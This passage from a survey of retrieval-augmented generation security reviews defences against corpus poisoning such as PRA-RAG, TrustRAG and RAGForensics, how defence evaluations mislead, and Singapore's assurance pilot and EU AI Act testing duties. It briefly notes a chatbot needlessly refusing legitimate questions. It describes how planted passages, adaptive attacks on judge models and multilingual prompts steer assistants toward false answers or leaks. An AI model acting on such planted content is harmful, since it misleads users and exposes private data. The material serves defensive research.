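Xiang and colleagues had refused to treat rank as reliable because attackers can manipulate it. Each position makes sense for a different kind of system. Engineers have spent years tuning web search engines to demote spam, so a high rank is some evidence of quality. In a company assistant that ranks passages only by similarity to the question, it is not, and the weighting would give the most trust to passages written to score well, such as PoisonedRAG's.

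### PRA-RAG: a limit on movement, not on error

The most recent of the three methods, by Tan and colleagues, combines embeddings instead of answers. By default, it retrieves eight passages and forms every possible group of three, 56 in all. It computes an embedding for each group from those of its passages, then finds the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups. It averages the embeddings of that group's three passages, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and passes the result to the generator.

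The idea is that groups of honest passages lie close together and form the majority. For *k* passages, *m* of them malicious, and groups of *n*, the condition is

$$\binom{k-m}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{k}{n}$$

If one of the eight passages is malicious, a majority of the groups (35 of 56) contain no malicious passages, but if two are malicious, only 20 groups contain none. The default setting therefore tolerates one malicious passage. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as having 20% of passages poisoned, but 20% of eight is 1.6, which they rounded down to one, so the actual share was 12.5%.

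Here are their results under a PoisonedRAG attack. Each cell gives the accuracy first and then the attack success rate.

| Generator | Dataset | No defence | RobustRAG, keywords | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 26% / 46% | 66% / 9% | 62% / 1% |
| Mistral 7B | MS-MARCO | 33% / 18% | 66% / 12% | 63% / 1% |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 17% / 48% | 56% / 24% | 37% / 3% |
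| Vicuna 7B | Natural Questions | 31% / 45% | 40% / 8% | 49% / 1% |
| Vicuna 7B | MS-MARCO | 35% / 33% | 40% / 7% | 68% / 1% |
| Vicuna 7B | HotpotQA | 23% / 43% | 31% / 10% | 49% / 0% |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison. With Vicuna, it was also more accurate than RobustRAG, but with Mistral it was less accurate, especially on HotpotQA. A low attack success rate does not guarantee high accuracy, because a system can avoid the attacker's answer and still give another wrong one.

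PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG about 26. Much of that gap may come from the implementation, since Xiang and colleagues measured less than 2 seconds for RobustRAG on short questions with a similar model. PRA-RAG also slows down quickly as the number of groups grows. With 16 passages it took more than a minute, which Tan and colleagues reduced to about 12 seconds by limiting it to a random sample of 200 groups.

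Tan and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far an attack can move the combined embedding, measured as an angle. Unlike RobustRAG's guarantee, this does not prove that the answer stays correct. In their main tests under attack, the average limit ranged from 48° to 134°, depending on the model, dataset and attack. Two embeddings at 90° have no measured similarity, so a limit above that rules out very little. Even a small angle could change an answer, because "20 weeks" and "40 weeks" may have very similar embeddings.

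The claim that the method selects honest passages also assumes that every group with a poisoned passage lies outside the honest cluster by some margin in the space of embeddings. Tan and colleagues call this condition necessary in the appendix, although they write in the main text that they do not need honest and poisoned passages to be strictly separate. Shen and colleagues had already criticised a similar assumption in TrustRAG as unrealistic, because an attacker will try to make planted passages resemble honest ones.

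PRA-RAG's low attack success rates do not depend on the proof. In one set of tests, Tan and colleagues used 20 passages, four of them poisoned. With groups of three, 560 of the 1,140 possible groups (49%) contain no poisoned passage, and with groups of five the share falls to 28%. Both shares are too low to meet the guarantee's condition, yet the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. The defence evidently works against these attacks for some other reason. Perhaps the poisoned passages happened to be easy to separate from the rest, in which case an adaptive attacker could try to make them harder to separate.

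## A survey of 135 studies: which defences the known attacks have produced

RobustRAG is one of 56 defences in a 2026 survey of secure RAG by Xu and colleagues. The survey also covers 64 papers that mainly describe attacks and 15 that mainly evaluate how well RAG systems withstand them. Comparing the groups shows which known weaknesses have led to defences and which have led to very few.

### How 17,256 records became 135 studies

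The team searched five academic databases for work that appeared between May 2020 and April 2026. Each record needed a term for RAG and a term for security in its title or abstract. The search returned 17,256 records, and merging duplicates left 8,262. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, screened the titles and abstracts and kept 636. After the team merged different versions of the same work, the model screened the full texts and found 552 eligible. Human experts chose 132 of these and added three more from citations.

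The experts looked for papers that added something distinct, such as a new mechanism or a new kind of data. The 135 studies were therefore selected for variety and don't include every published study. If ten teams had published similar filters, the survey might include only one or two of them.

Each attack or defence has one main label, for the point where the attacker or defender first acts.

| Point of action | Attack papers | Defence papers |
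|---|---|---|
| Corpus, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Use of retrieved passages | 1 | 21 |
| Private content: extraction, or access control and privacy | 16 | 19 |

PoisonedRAG is in the first row because the attacker plants documents, and RobustRAG is in the third because it works on passages the system has already retrieved.

### RAGForensics: from a bad answer to its source

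RAGForensics, one of the four corpus defences, starts from a user's complaint (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Suppose an employee asks about parental leave, gets the answer "40 weeks", knows this is wrong and presses a feedback button. RAGForensics repeats the search and takes the five best passages. A language model then judges separately whether each passage would lead a reader to answer "40 weeks", without considering whether the figure is true.

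The software sets aside any passages that promote the reported answer and searches again, so that the next-best passages move up. It stops when it has five passages that do not promote that answer, then removes the ones it set aside from the corpus.

This relies on PoisonedRAG's finding that a planted passage must match the question closely to reach the prompt. The passages responsible should therefore be near the top of the same search, so the software can find them without checking millions of others.

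The researchers tested the method with three attacks on three datasets, using 50 wrong answers for each combination. The method classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones, and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones.

Tracing comes too late for the person who received the false answer, but it can shorten the time others are exposed. It also depends on someone noticing the error, and an employee might question an answer of 40 weeks but believe one of 18. Zhang and colleagues add that tracing doesn't work for attacks that cause random errors, because complaints about those errors contain too little information.

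RAGForensics could also find the source of an accidental error, such as the satirical article behind Google's advice to eat rocks, because its language model does not check whether passages are true. But if someone reports a correct answer as wrong, RAGForensics could flag legitimate passages, so a person should check the result before the software deletes anything.

### TrustRAG: removing passages that are too alike

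*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses another property of PoisonedRAG. When an attacker plants several passages for one question, the same language model writes them all to support the same false answer, so their embeddings lie unusually close together. TrustRAG appeared in January 2025, 11 months after the first version of PoisonedRAG. By then, AI Overviews and Microsoft 365 Copilot were already in wide use.

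TrustRAG first sorts the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each embedding in the group whose centre is nearest. It then measures how much wording the passages in each group share. If a group's embeddings are close together and its passages share a lot of wording, TrustRAG removes the group. If a group contains one planted passage among legitimate ones, its passages share less wording, so the filter keeps them all.

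In the second stage, the generator produces text about the question from its training. It compares this text with the remaining passages, discards conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

The table shows attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator.

| Planted passages, out of five | Ordinary RAG | Filter only | Both stages |
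|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The filter does little against a single planted passage, because there is no other planted passage for it to match. In that case, the second stage provides most of the protection. The whole process takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

Even when all five passages were planted, TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly. The correct answers probably came from the generator's training, since the questions were about facts in Wikipedia. A model has not learned a company's leave policy in training, so TrustRAG's second stage would have nothing reliable to compare the passages with.

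The filter could also remove honest passages that happen to be alike, such as four drafts of the same policy in a shared folder.

### Teaching the generator to discount bad documents

A third approach leaves the bad passages in the prompt and changes how the generator uses them. Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) designed *InstructRAG* for ordinary retrieval errors, not attacks. They take questions with known answers, retrieve documents for each, and ask a model to explain which documents are useful and how they lead to the answer. These explanations serve as examples in the prompt or as training data. The generator then writes the same kind of explanation for each new question.

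On Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B answered 56.8% of questions correctly with ordinary RAG, 62.1% with the examples and 65.7% after training. Zhou and colleagues later tested the version with examples against PoisonedRAG, planting one passage per question. With Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 73% to 37%. But with GPT-4o, it raised the rate from 48% to 63% on HotpotQA and from 24% to 35% on MS-MARCO. Perhaps the examples teach a generator to look for a passage that leads neatly to an answer, as a planted passage does.

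In *RbFT*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) replaced retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, false ones, or ones that were on the right subject but unhelpful, and found that the false ones reduced accuracy most. They then trained models on 20,000 questions with some of the documents replaced in the same way. The models learned to label each document as helpful or as one of the three bad kinds, and to give the correct answer anyway. The method adds no steps when the system answers a question, and Tu and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods when retrieval was very poor.

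Like TrustRAG's second stage, a model trained in this way still needs its own knowledge or other documents to recognise a false one.

### Three mismatches between attacks and defences

Xu and colleagues find that 42 attacks begin in the corpus but only four defences do. Two of the four, including RAGForensics, trace documents after a bad answer. The other two keep verifiable records of where evidence came from.

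Later defences can also counter planted documents, so the gap is smaller than it looks. By the survey's descriptions, 28 of the 33 defences in the retrieval and generation rows deal with false, misleading or hostile material. But a late defence usually leaves the planted document in the corpus and has to catch it every time someone asks a relevant question. If it misses the document 1% of the time, 1,000 relevant questions will produce about ten failures, all of which could be prevented by rejecting the document when it arrives.

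The second mismatch is in what the attacker needs to know in advance. In 31 of the 64 attack papers, the attacker does not need a fixed list of questions or records. Some of these attackers plant text to affect any future question on a topic, while others explore an unknown corpus, as in RAGCrawler. Only two defences and one evaluation study focus on attacks of this kind.

Both of those defences protect private information, one by replacing the corpus with artificial data and the other by limiting what a series of questions can reveal. The survey therefore lists no defence designed against poisoning that targets unforeseen questions. Some existing defences may still work against it, since TrustRAG's filter, for example, runs on every question, but tests on a fixed list of targeted questions cannot show whether they do.

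The survey gives no count for the third mismatch. Many filters look for odd text, such as text with unpredictable wording or little support from other passages. *SeCon-RAG* (2025), like TrustRAG, relies partly on planted documents having similar phrasing. Newer attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus, and an attack that plants only one document forms no cluster.

Xu and colleagues recommend signals that are harder to disguise, including a document's origin, its behaviour across many questions and its influence on the answer. RAGForensics already uses influence, which is harder to hide because a planted passage has to push the generator towards the false answer even when it reads like any other.

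### Whether counting papers measures protection

One defence can stop many attacks, as parameterised queries did for SQL injection, and ten defences can all fail together if they share a false assumption. A company that indexes only policies approved by its personnel department has a useful corpus defence but is unlikely to publish a paper about it.

The counts also depend on how a survey classifies defences. Tran and colleagues put tracing in a separate stage at the end of the process. If the Hong Kong survey did the same, its corpus row would fall from four defences to two, with no change in the protection available.

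In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed a different selection of 152 papers and also found more work on attacks than on defences. Data poisoning was the largest category, at 28.4%, while general defence frameworks made up 14.9%. Xu and colleagues advise readers to treat the numbers in their own survey as broad patterns, not exact measurements. The near-empty categories are more informative than the ratios because they show which problems researchers have hardly tried to solve.

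### A defence that blocks attacks and causes new errors

Most papers judge a defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show how this measure can hide errors that the defence itself causes. They took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and had a model answer every question under four conditions, with clean or poisoned documents and the defence off or on, keeping everything else the same.

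The table gives their results for TrustRAG on HotpotQA, with Llama 3 8B and one planted passage per question. It shows how many of 100 answers contained the attacker's false answer.

| Documents | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

With poisoned documents, the total was 60 both times, but for different questions:

| Poisoned documents | Defence on: false answer present | Defence on: false answer absent |
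|---|---|---|
| Defence off: false answer present | 40 | 20 |
| Defence off: false answer absent | 20 | 20 |

A paper that counted only blocked attacks would credit TrustRAG with stopping 20 out of 60. The net reduction is

$$N = P - J$$

where *P* is the number of false answers the defence prevented and *J* the number it introduced. Here it is 20 − 20 = 0. With so few questions, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 12 percentage points worse to 13 better.

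Subtracting the clean result to isolate the effect of the poison can also mislead. The difference between poisoned and clean documents was 60 − 17 = 43 with the defence off and 60 − 29 = 31 with it on. The apparent improvement of 12 comes entirely from the defence's worse result on clean documents.

However, an answer can contain a false claim without endorsing it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that had changed and found that 16 of the 20 apparent preventions were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 apparent new errors were. In the other 14, the answer mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore helped overall in these cases, but it also caused six false answers.

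PoisonedRAG's tests had the same problem, but a manual check changed the results only slightly. The problem is much larger when a defence makes the generator discuss conflicting evidence. TrustRAG's answers were also long, with a median of about 170 words in one set of tests, which leaves more room for such mentions.

When a second language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, it counted 35 such answers with TrustRAG off and 11 with it on. The scoring method also changed which defence did better. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, TrustRAG had 46 false answers and a version of RobustRAG had 42 when scored by text matching, but 7 and 20 when scored by the second model.

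In a check of 95 answers, the judge gave a clear yes or no for 69, of which 64 matched human judgements, and gave no clear verdict on the other 26. It also could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to other, unpoisoned HotpotQA questions were correct, so the defence's effect on ordinary use remains unknown. Dahal and Xiong adapted the defences to a common system, so their results may differ from those of the original software.

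With one planted passage, a plain instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsed false answers from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

The number of planted passages can also reverse a result. One detector makes the system refuse to answer when the retrieval scores show an unusual gap. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 false answers with one planted passage and none of 96 with five. Five planted passages filled every place in the prompt, so none of them stood out from genuine passages. TrustRAG did better with five, cutting the number of answers containing the false claim from 96 to 32.

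### Why few defences have faced an adaptive attacker

Xu and colleagues found that researchers had tested few defences against adaptive attackers. The exceptions they name are RobustRAG and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims against other sources. Attack papers often omit similar tests. *DenialRAG* (2026), for example, tests a single-document attack against five defences but does not assume that the attacker knows which one is in use.

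One reason for omitting adaptive attacks is probably the amount of work. A team can run an existing attack against any number of defences, but it has to design an adaptive attack for each one. The team that built the defence usually does this itself, and it has little to gain from breaking its own work. There is also no shared set of tests that would make the omission obvious.

Zhang and colleagues did test RAGForensics in this way. In one attack, the planted passage also included a claim that it supported the correct answer. In another, it contained both the correct answer and the false one. RAGForensics still classified at least 96.4% of passages correctly.

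Both attacks try to mislead the language model that judges each passage. A harder test might use a passage that looks harmless on its own. Dahal and Xiong tried to plant passages that produce a false answer only when combined with a genuine one. This worked as intended for seven of 311 questions, so the attack is hard to carry out. However, a defence that judges passages one at a time may be poor at detecting it.

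A failed adaptive attack is also hard to interpret, because the defence may have been strong or the attack weak. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes three adaptive attacks on a system that searches linked facts about building rules. None did better than the ordinary attack. But one failed to produce any text to plant for 40 of the 72 items, and in a later test of one layer of the defence, only one of the three attacks had been designed to evade that layer. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a more capable attacker could do.

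### What a fair test would report

Xu and colleagues propose a standard summary for every test. It would state what the attacker knows and can change, how much the attacker may plant, how the target system is set up and whether the attack adapts to the defence. It would also report the quality of ordinary answers, the delay and the statistical uncertainty. They want researchers to test each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except what is kept secret.

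Comparing the four matched conditions would also measure the errors that a defence causes. If researchers also save the answers, others can rescore them with a better method. Testing new questions on the same subjects would show whether the protection extends beyond the questions the researchers chose.

Correct answers, false answers and refusals need separate counts. Suppose two defences each face 100 questions under attack:

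| Defence | Correct | Attacker's false answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 68 |

B has the lower attack success rate, but it fails to answer most of the questions. With only 100 questions, the difference between five false answers and two could also easily be due to chance.

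## Testing before release: Singapore's assurance pilot and European law

Bloomberg's results are a reason to test a whole RAG system and not only its model. In 2025 a programme in Singapore did this with 17 applications built for real use. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), brought the organisations that had built them together with 16 specialist testing firms. Testing took place in March and April, and the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out what the participants learned.

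Thirteen of the applications used RAG, according to the summary in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*. They included public chatbots run by Changi Airport and an insurer, and internal assistants at a wealth manager and a manufacturer. The foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025) describes another, a platform for searching a company's own data, and its *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) covers a customer service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia.

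Most of this testing took place after release. Nine of the 17 applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. The foundation and IMDA did not ask to see the results, so the pilot documents how companies test such systems but gives no overall failure rate.

### One assistant from start to finish

Unique, which makes AI tools for financial firms, entered the pilot with an assistant that helps bank advisers search lists of stocks and draft recommendations from fact sheets. The German firm QuantPi tested it (AI Verify Foundation, *Unique x QuantPi*, 2025).

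Unique and QuantPi began with a long list of risks, including advice that breaks consumer protection rules, bias towards particular markets, and advisers misusing the tool for their own gain. In the time available, they tested only whether the assistant found the right material and answered accurately from it. Unique supplied about 100 anonymised real examples, and QuantPi made another 100 by altering them, for instance by adding typing errors.

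QuantPi tested the search separately from the answers. The retriever returned ten passages per question, and QuantPi calculated three scores. Lenient retrieval accuracy is the share of questions for which a relevant passage appears anywhere among the ten. Mean reciprocal rank also rewards the retriever for putting that passage near the top:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

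where *Q* is the set of questions and *rᵢ* is the position of the first relevant passage for question *i*. A question with no relevant passage adds zero. If the relevant passage comes first for one question, second for another and is missing for a third, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5, and lenient retrieval accuracy is 67%.

The third score, word overlap rate, is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in a retrieved passage. QuantPi found it the most useful of the three for this assistant, but it can give the wrong document a high score. If the reference answer is "Parental leave lasts 20 weeks", an old policy containing the sentence "Parental leave lasts 12 weeks" matches four of the five words and scores 80%.

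To judge the answers, QuantPi compared the embedding of each one with that of a reference answer. It also had a language model split each answer into claims and check how many of them the retrieved passages supported, a measure called faithfulness. Scoring the search and the answer separately helps to locate a fault, as three ways of getting the leave question wrong show:

| What went wrong | Relevant passage retrieved | Answer faithful to passages | Answer correct |
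|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever found only the 2019 policy, and the generator repeated it | No | Yes | No |
| The retriever found the current policy, but the generator misstated it | Yes | No | No |
| The retriever found the current policy and a planted one, and the generator repeated the planted one | Yes | Yes | No |

The first fault requires a better search, and the second requires a better prompt or model. In the third case, both intermediate scores look fine. Testers can detect the planted passage only by comparing the system's answer with a reference answer, and they have reference answers only for questions they thought to ask.

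Unique's own account, *AI Verify Foundation*, reports that the results led to changes in the company's search and prompts, but gives no scores from before and after the changes. The test took 16 hours of Unique's staff time and 60 of QuantPi's, plus $3.60 in direct model costs. Both companies acknowledged that the small sample gave the results low statistical significance. They also had no comparable system to help them judge whether a score of 0.4, for example, was good or bad.

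### More questions, less access

AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports that the firm Verify AI sent the insurer's road safety chatbot far more questions: 10,000 ordinary queries, 100,000 on road safety matters that the chatbot's source document might not cover, and 50,000 adversarial ones. Verify AI found frequent hallucinations but had difficulty confirming or explaining them, because it could see only the final answers, not the passages the retriever had selected. Many of the apparent errors turned out to be refusals to answer legitimate questions.

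QuantPi had 200 examples and access to the retrieved passages, and could tell whether a fault came from the search or the generator. Verify AI could not do this with 160,000 queries, and it called for minimum transparency standards in future audits.

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 adversarial prompts to see whether it would produce harmful content, such as hate speech or help with illegal activities. No accepted threshold existed for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport had to interpret the results by its own standards. PRISM Eval also compared the chatbot with language models that had no retrieval, though it acknowledged that these differ considerably from the chatbot.

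Guardrails AI, the other firm, simulated about 100 conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base. Automated judges checked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals. The firm adjusted the judges over three or four rounds to match the criteria it had discussed with the airport. People then reviewed a sample of the verdicts.

Attacks on the manufacturer's assistant succeeded nearly twice as often in Chinese as in English, which shows why a test needs to cover every language that employees use. The testing firm Vulcan ran more than 800 cases in each language (AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025)). Vulcan concluded that RAG had made the answers more accurate but also "widened the leakage surface". It recommended checking permissions for each document, and masking highly confidential information before indexing.

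At the wealth manager, LatticeFlow AI ran the same tests first with a few relevant documents in the corpus and then with the full database (AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025)). If a system does well with the few documents but badly with the full database, the search is a likely cause. The project also added information about documents and their validity to the knowledge base, which could help an adviser notice that a source is out of date. For privacy reasons, LatticeFlow supplied its own test data and did not analyse the firm's documents or its employees' prompts.

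In these five projects, the testers attacked through the user's side of the conversation. None describes planting a false document in the corpus, although the first version of *PoisonedRAG* had been public for a year. The organisations' priorities probably explain this. The foundation counts inaccuracy as a risk for 15 of the 17 applications, but security for only three and inappropriate disclosure of data for another three.

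### From the pilot to written guidance

Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Most testers used only a few hundred cases, partly because deciding what to test had taken up much of the time.

The AI Verify Foundation advises organisations to choose tests based on what a failure would mean in their own setting. A general score for a medical summary might weight every fact equally, but leaving the number of polyps out of a colonoscopy summary could make it useless. The foundation also recommends inspecting intermediate steps and checking automated judges against human experts.

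IMDA turned these lessons into voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It covers inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. The kit advises organisations to set pass marks before testing, so that they are not tempted to change them after seeing the results. It also advises them to consider inspecting the retriever even when the answers are right, because a generator can give a correct answer after receiving irrelevant documents.

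The kit includes tests for indirect prompt injection, which fills one of the pilot's gaps, but corpus poisoning is not among the kit's five main risks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, includes poisoned data in its list of the ten main risks for language model applications, under vector and embedding weaknesses. The same entry covers leaks between users who share a database and the recovery of text from embeddings. OWASP recommends databases that enforce permissions, checks on where documents come from, and logs of what the retriever returns. One of the manufacturer's goals in the pilot was to align with the OWASP list, but that list is also voluntary.

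Pass marks can be generous. IMDA cites Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe answers. A chatbot could therefore give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. The guidance calls for an investigation after a single case of the most serious failures, such as answers that could mislead citizens.

Singapore has continued to pair deployers with testers in a programme it calls a sandbox. One of its case studies, *Jingjai*, covers a RAG-based insurance assistant for employees. The testers checked the assistant for data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts in several languages, including English and Thai.

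### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of questions, and a tester picks *n* questions at random from those that people really ask. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this to several test sizes, assuming that the tester found no failures at all.

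| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | Top of IMDA's suggested minimum for a narrow topic |
| 200 | 1.5% | Number of examples in Unique's test |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Ordinary queries sent to the insurer's chatbot |
| 21 million | 1 in 7 million | Google's figure for policy violations in AI Overviews |

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can only just rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. A system that fails once in 1,500 questions has a 14% chance of passing all 3,000. If it answers a million questions a day, it will fail on nearly 700 of them.

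It takes about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.01%. In a guest article in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 are enough, and IMDA repeats the figure, but 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of revealing such a failure.

A large company could run 21 million tests, but it could not feasibly have people check the answers. At one minute per answer, checking would take one person 350,000 hours, or nearly 200 years of full-time work. Large tests therefore depend on automated judges, which also make mistakes. If a judge misses half of all failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

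The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. An altered copy of a question is likely to fail when the original does, so Unique's 200 examples may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, which would put the limit closer to 3%. The result applies only to the corpus at the time of the test. Guardrails AI used a snapshot of the airport's knowledge base, which would not have included a faulty document added the next day.

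### Why the limit does not apply to attackers

The 3/*n* rule applies to questions picked at random, but an attacker picks the worst one available. Suppose only one of a million possible emails makes an assistant leak a file. A random sample of 3,000 emails has a 0.3% chance of including it. The tester can correctly report a very low failure rate, but an attacker who has found that email can send it to every customer.

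An attacker who has not yet found a vulnerability can keep trying. If each automated attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need the same number of tests, all without a failure, to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

Adversarial testing searches for the worst inputs. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but a failed search shows only that these testers did not find one with the methods and time they had. PRISM Eval reports the average number of steps it needs to get an unwanted answer. This is a reasonable measure of the work an attack takes, but a better method of attack could quickly reduce it. A proof like RobustRAG's covers the worst possible passage, but only while the attacker controls no more than the stated number of passages.

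### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them with an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintain that level throughout each system's life, and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, systems should also withstand errors and inconsistencies, and providers should take measures against attacks, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality.

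The article describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, but planting a document in a RAG corpus leaves the training data untouched. A provider would still have to deal with the attack, because the article also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A planted passage could also count as an input designed to make the model fail. But a company that addressed only the attacks the article names might protect its training data and overlook its corpus.

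Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets no failure rate and prescribes no test. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. For most high-risk uses, providers may assess their own compliance, so the law does not generally require an outside tester like those in Singapore. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. Testing a model alone can miss faults that appear only when the model is used with retrieval.

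Whether a RAG product counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. The law's Annex III lists sensitive areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and the courts. A RAG tool that helps a judge with legal research would normally be covered, but the same tool usually would not be if a law firm used it. An assistant that ranks job applicants would be covered, but not one that only tells employees how long parental leave lasts. Annex I concerns products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Neither list includes general web search or office assistants, so Article 15 would not have required Google to test AI Overviews for data voids, or Microsoft to test Copilot for leaks through email.

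The duties also do not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The EU postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that releases a high-risk RAG product in 2026 may therefore never have to meet Article 15 for that version.

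### Whether to test first

If a company repairs a fault before release, no user encounters it. This matters most for private documents, because a later repair cannot undo a leak. The case for testing first is therefore stronger for an assistant that reads employees' email than for one that summarises public web pages.

Changes to the design, such as adding access rules, are also likely to be cheaper before release. Many participants in the pilot spent 50 to 100 hours on a test, but none compared the cost of making the same change before and after release, so the size of the saving is unknown.

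After the launch of AI Overviews, Google raised the objection that some faults appear only in use. Simulated users can find some of these. At the airport, simulated conversations revealed patterns that nobody had planned to test, so Guardrails AI changed its priorities midway.

A company can release the system in stages to handle the faults that remain. Suppose each user asks one question a day, and a fault spoils one answer in 10,000. The company notices the fault after 20 bad answers and takes a week to repair it while the system stays on.

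| | Release to 1 million people | First stage of 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers per day | 100 | 1 |
| Time until the company notices | Less than a day | 20 days |
| Bad answers before it notices | 20 | 20 |
| Bad answers during the repair | 700 | 7 |
| Total | 720 | 27 |

The fault takes much longer to show up in the smaller group, and almost all the benefit of the smaller release comes from having fewer bad answers during the week of repair. If the company could switch the system off as soon as it noticed the fault, both releases would produce about 20 bad answers.

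Staged release protects much less against attackers. Early users seldom attempt attacks, so Copilot's early access programme was unlikely to reveal its leaks. An attacker may also wait until the product has more users and more to steal. The first users can also differ from later ones. If the manufacturer had started with only English speakers, it would have missed the weaker protection in Chinese.

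Monitoring after release can catch faults that testing missed, and IMDA calls it essential. It works best for visible failures, such as a wrong answer that a user complains about, and works badly for leaks that users are unlikely to notice, such as EchoLeak, or for extraction through ordinary questions. Monitoring also requires the company to keep records of questions and answers, which it must protect because they may contain private information.

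Another objection is that delay also does harm. While a company tests an assistant, its employees keep searching through files by hand, and they make mistakes too. IMDA suggests human performance as one possible pass mark, which would mean comparing the assistant's error rate with theirs. A delay of a few weeks, the usual length of a test in the pilot, is easy to justify for a system with access to confidential files. Waiting for 21 million clean tests of a canteen menu assistant would be unreasonable. But the company that decides how long to test also loses by waiting, while much of the harm from a leak falls on customers. A competitor that skips the tests can reach the market first, and voluntary guidance doesn't prevent that.

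Testing also produces knowledge that attackers can use. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and then both publish the details. Aim Labs and Microsoft did this with EchoLeak, which Microsoft could fix for every customer at once.

Coordinated disclosure works less well for a class of weakness such as prompt injection, because there is no complete fix to wait for. No single company can fix corpus poisoning for everyone who runs a RAG system, either. If such research were kept secret, developers could not test for the problem, while attackers could still discover it. As a compromise, researchers can publish the mechanism and withhold working attacks on particular products, but a capable attacker can often work out the rest.

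Secrecy about test results has a drawback too, because it limits what other companies can learn. The participants in the Singapore pilot published their methods and general lessons but kept most of their findings private, and some testers were reluctant to reveal how their attacks worked. A company with a similar assistant can learn from the pilot that it should test in Chinese, but it can't learn which fault to look for first.
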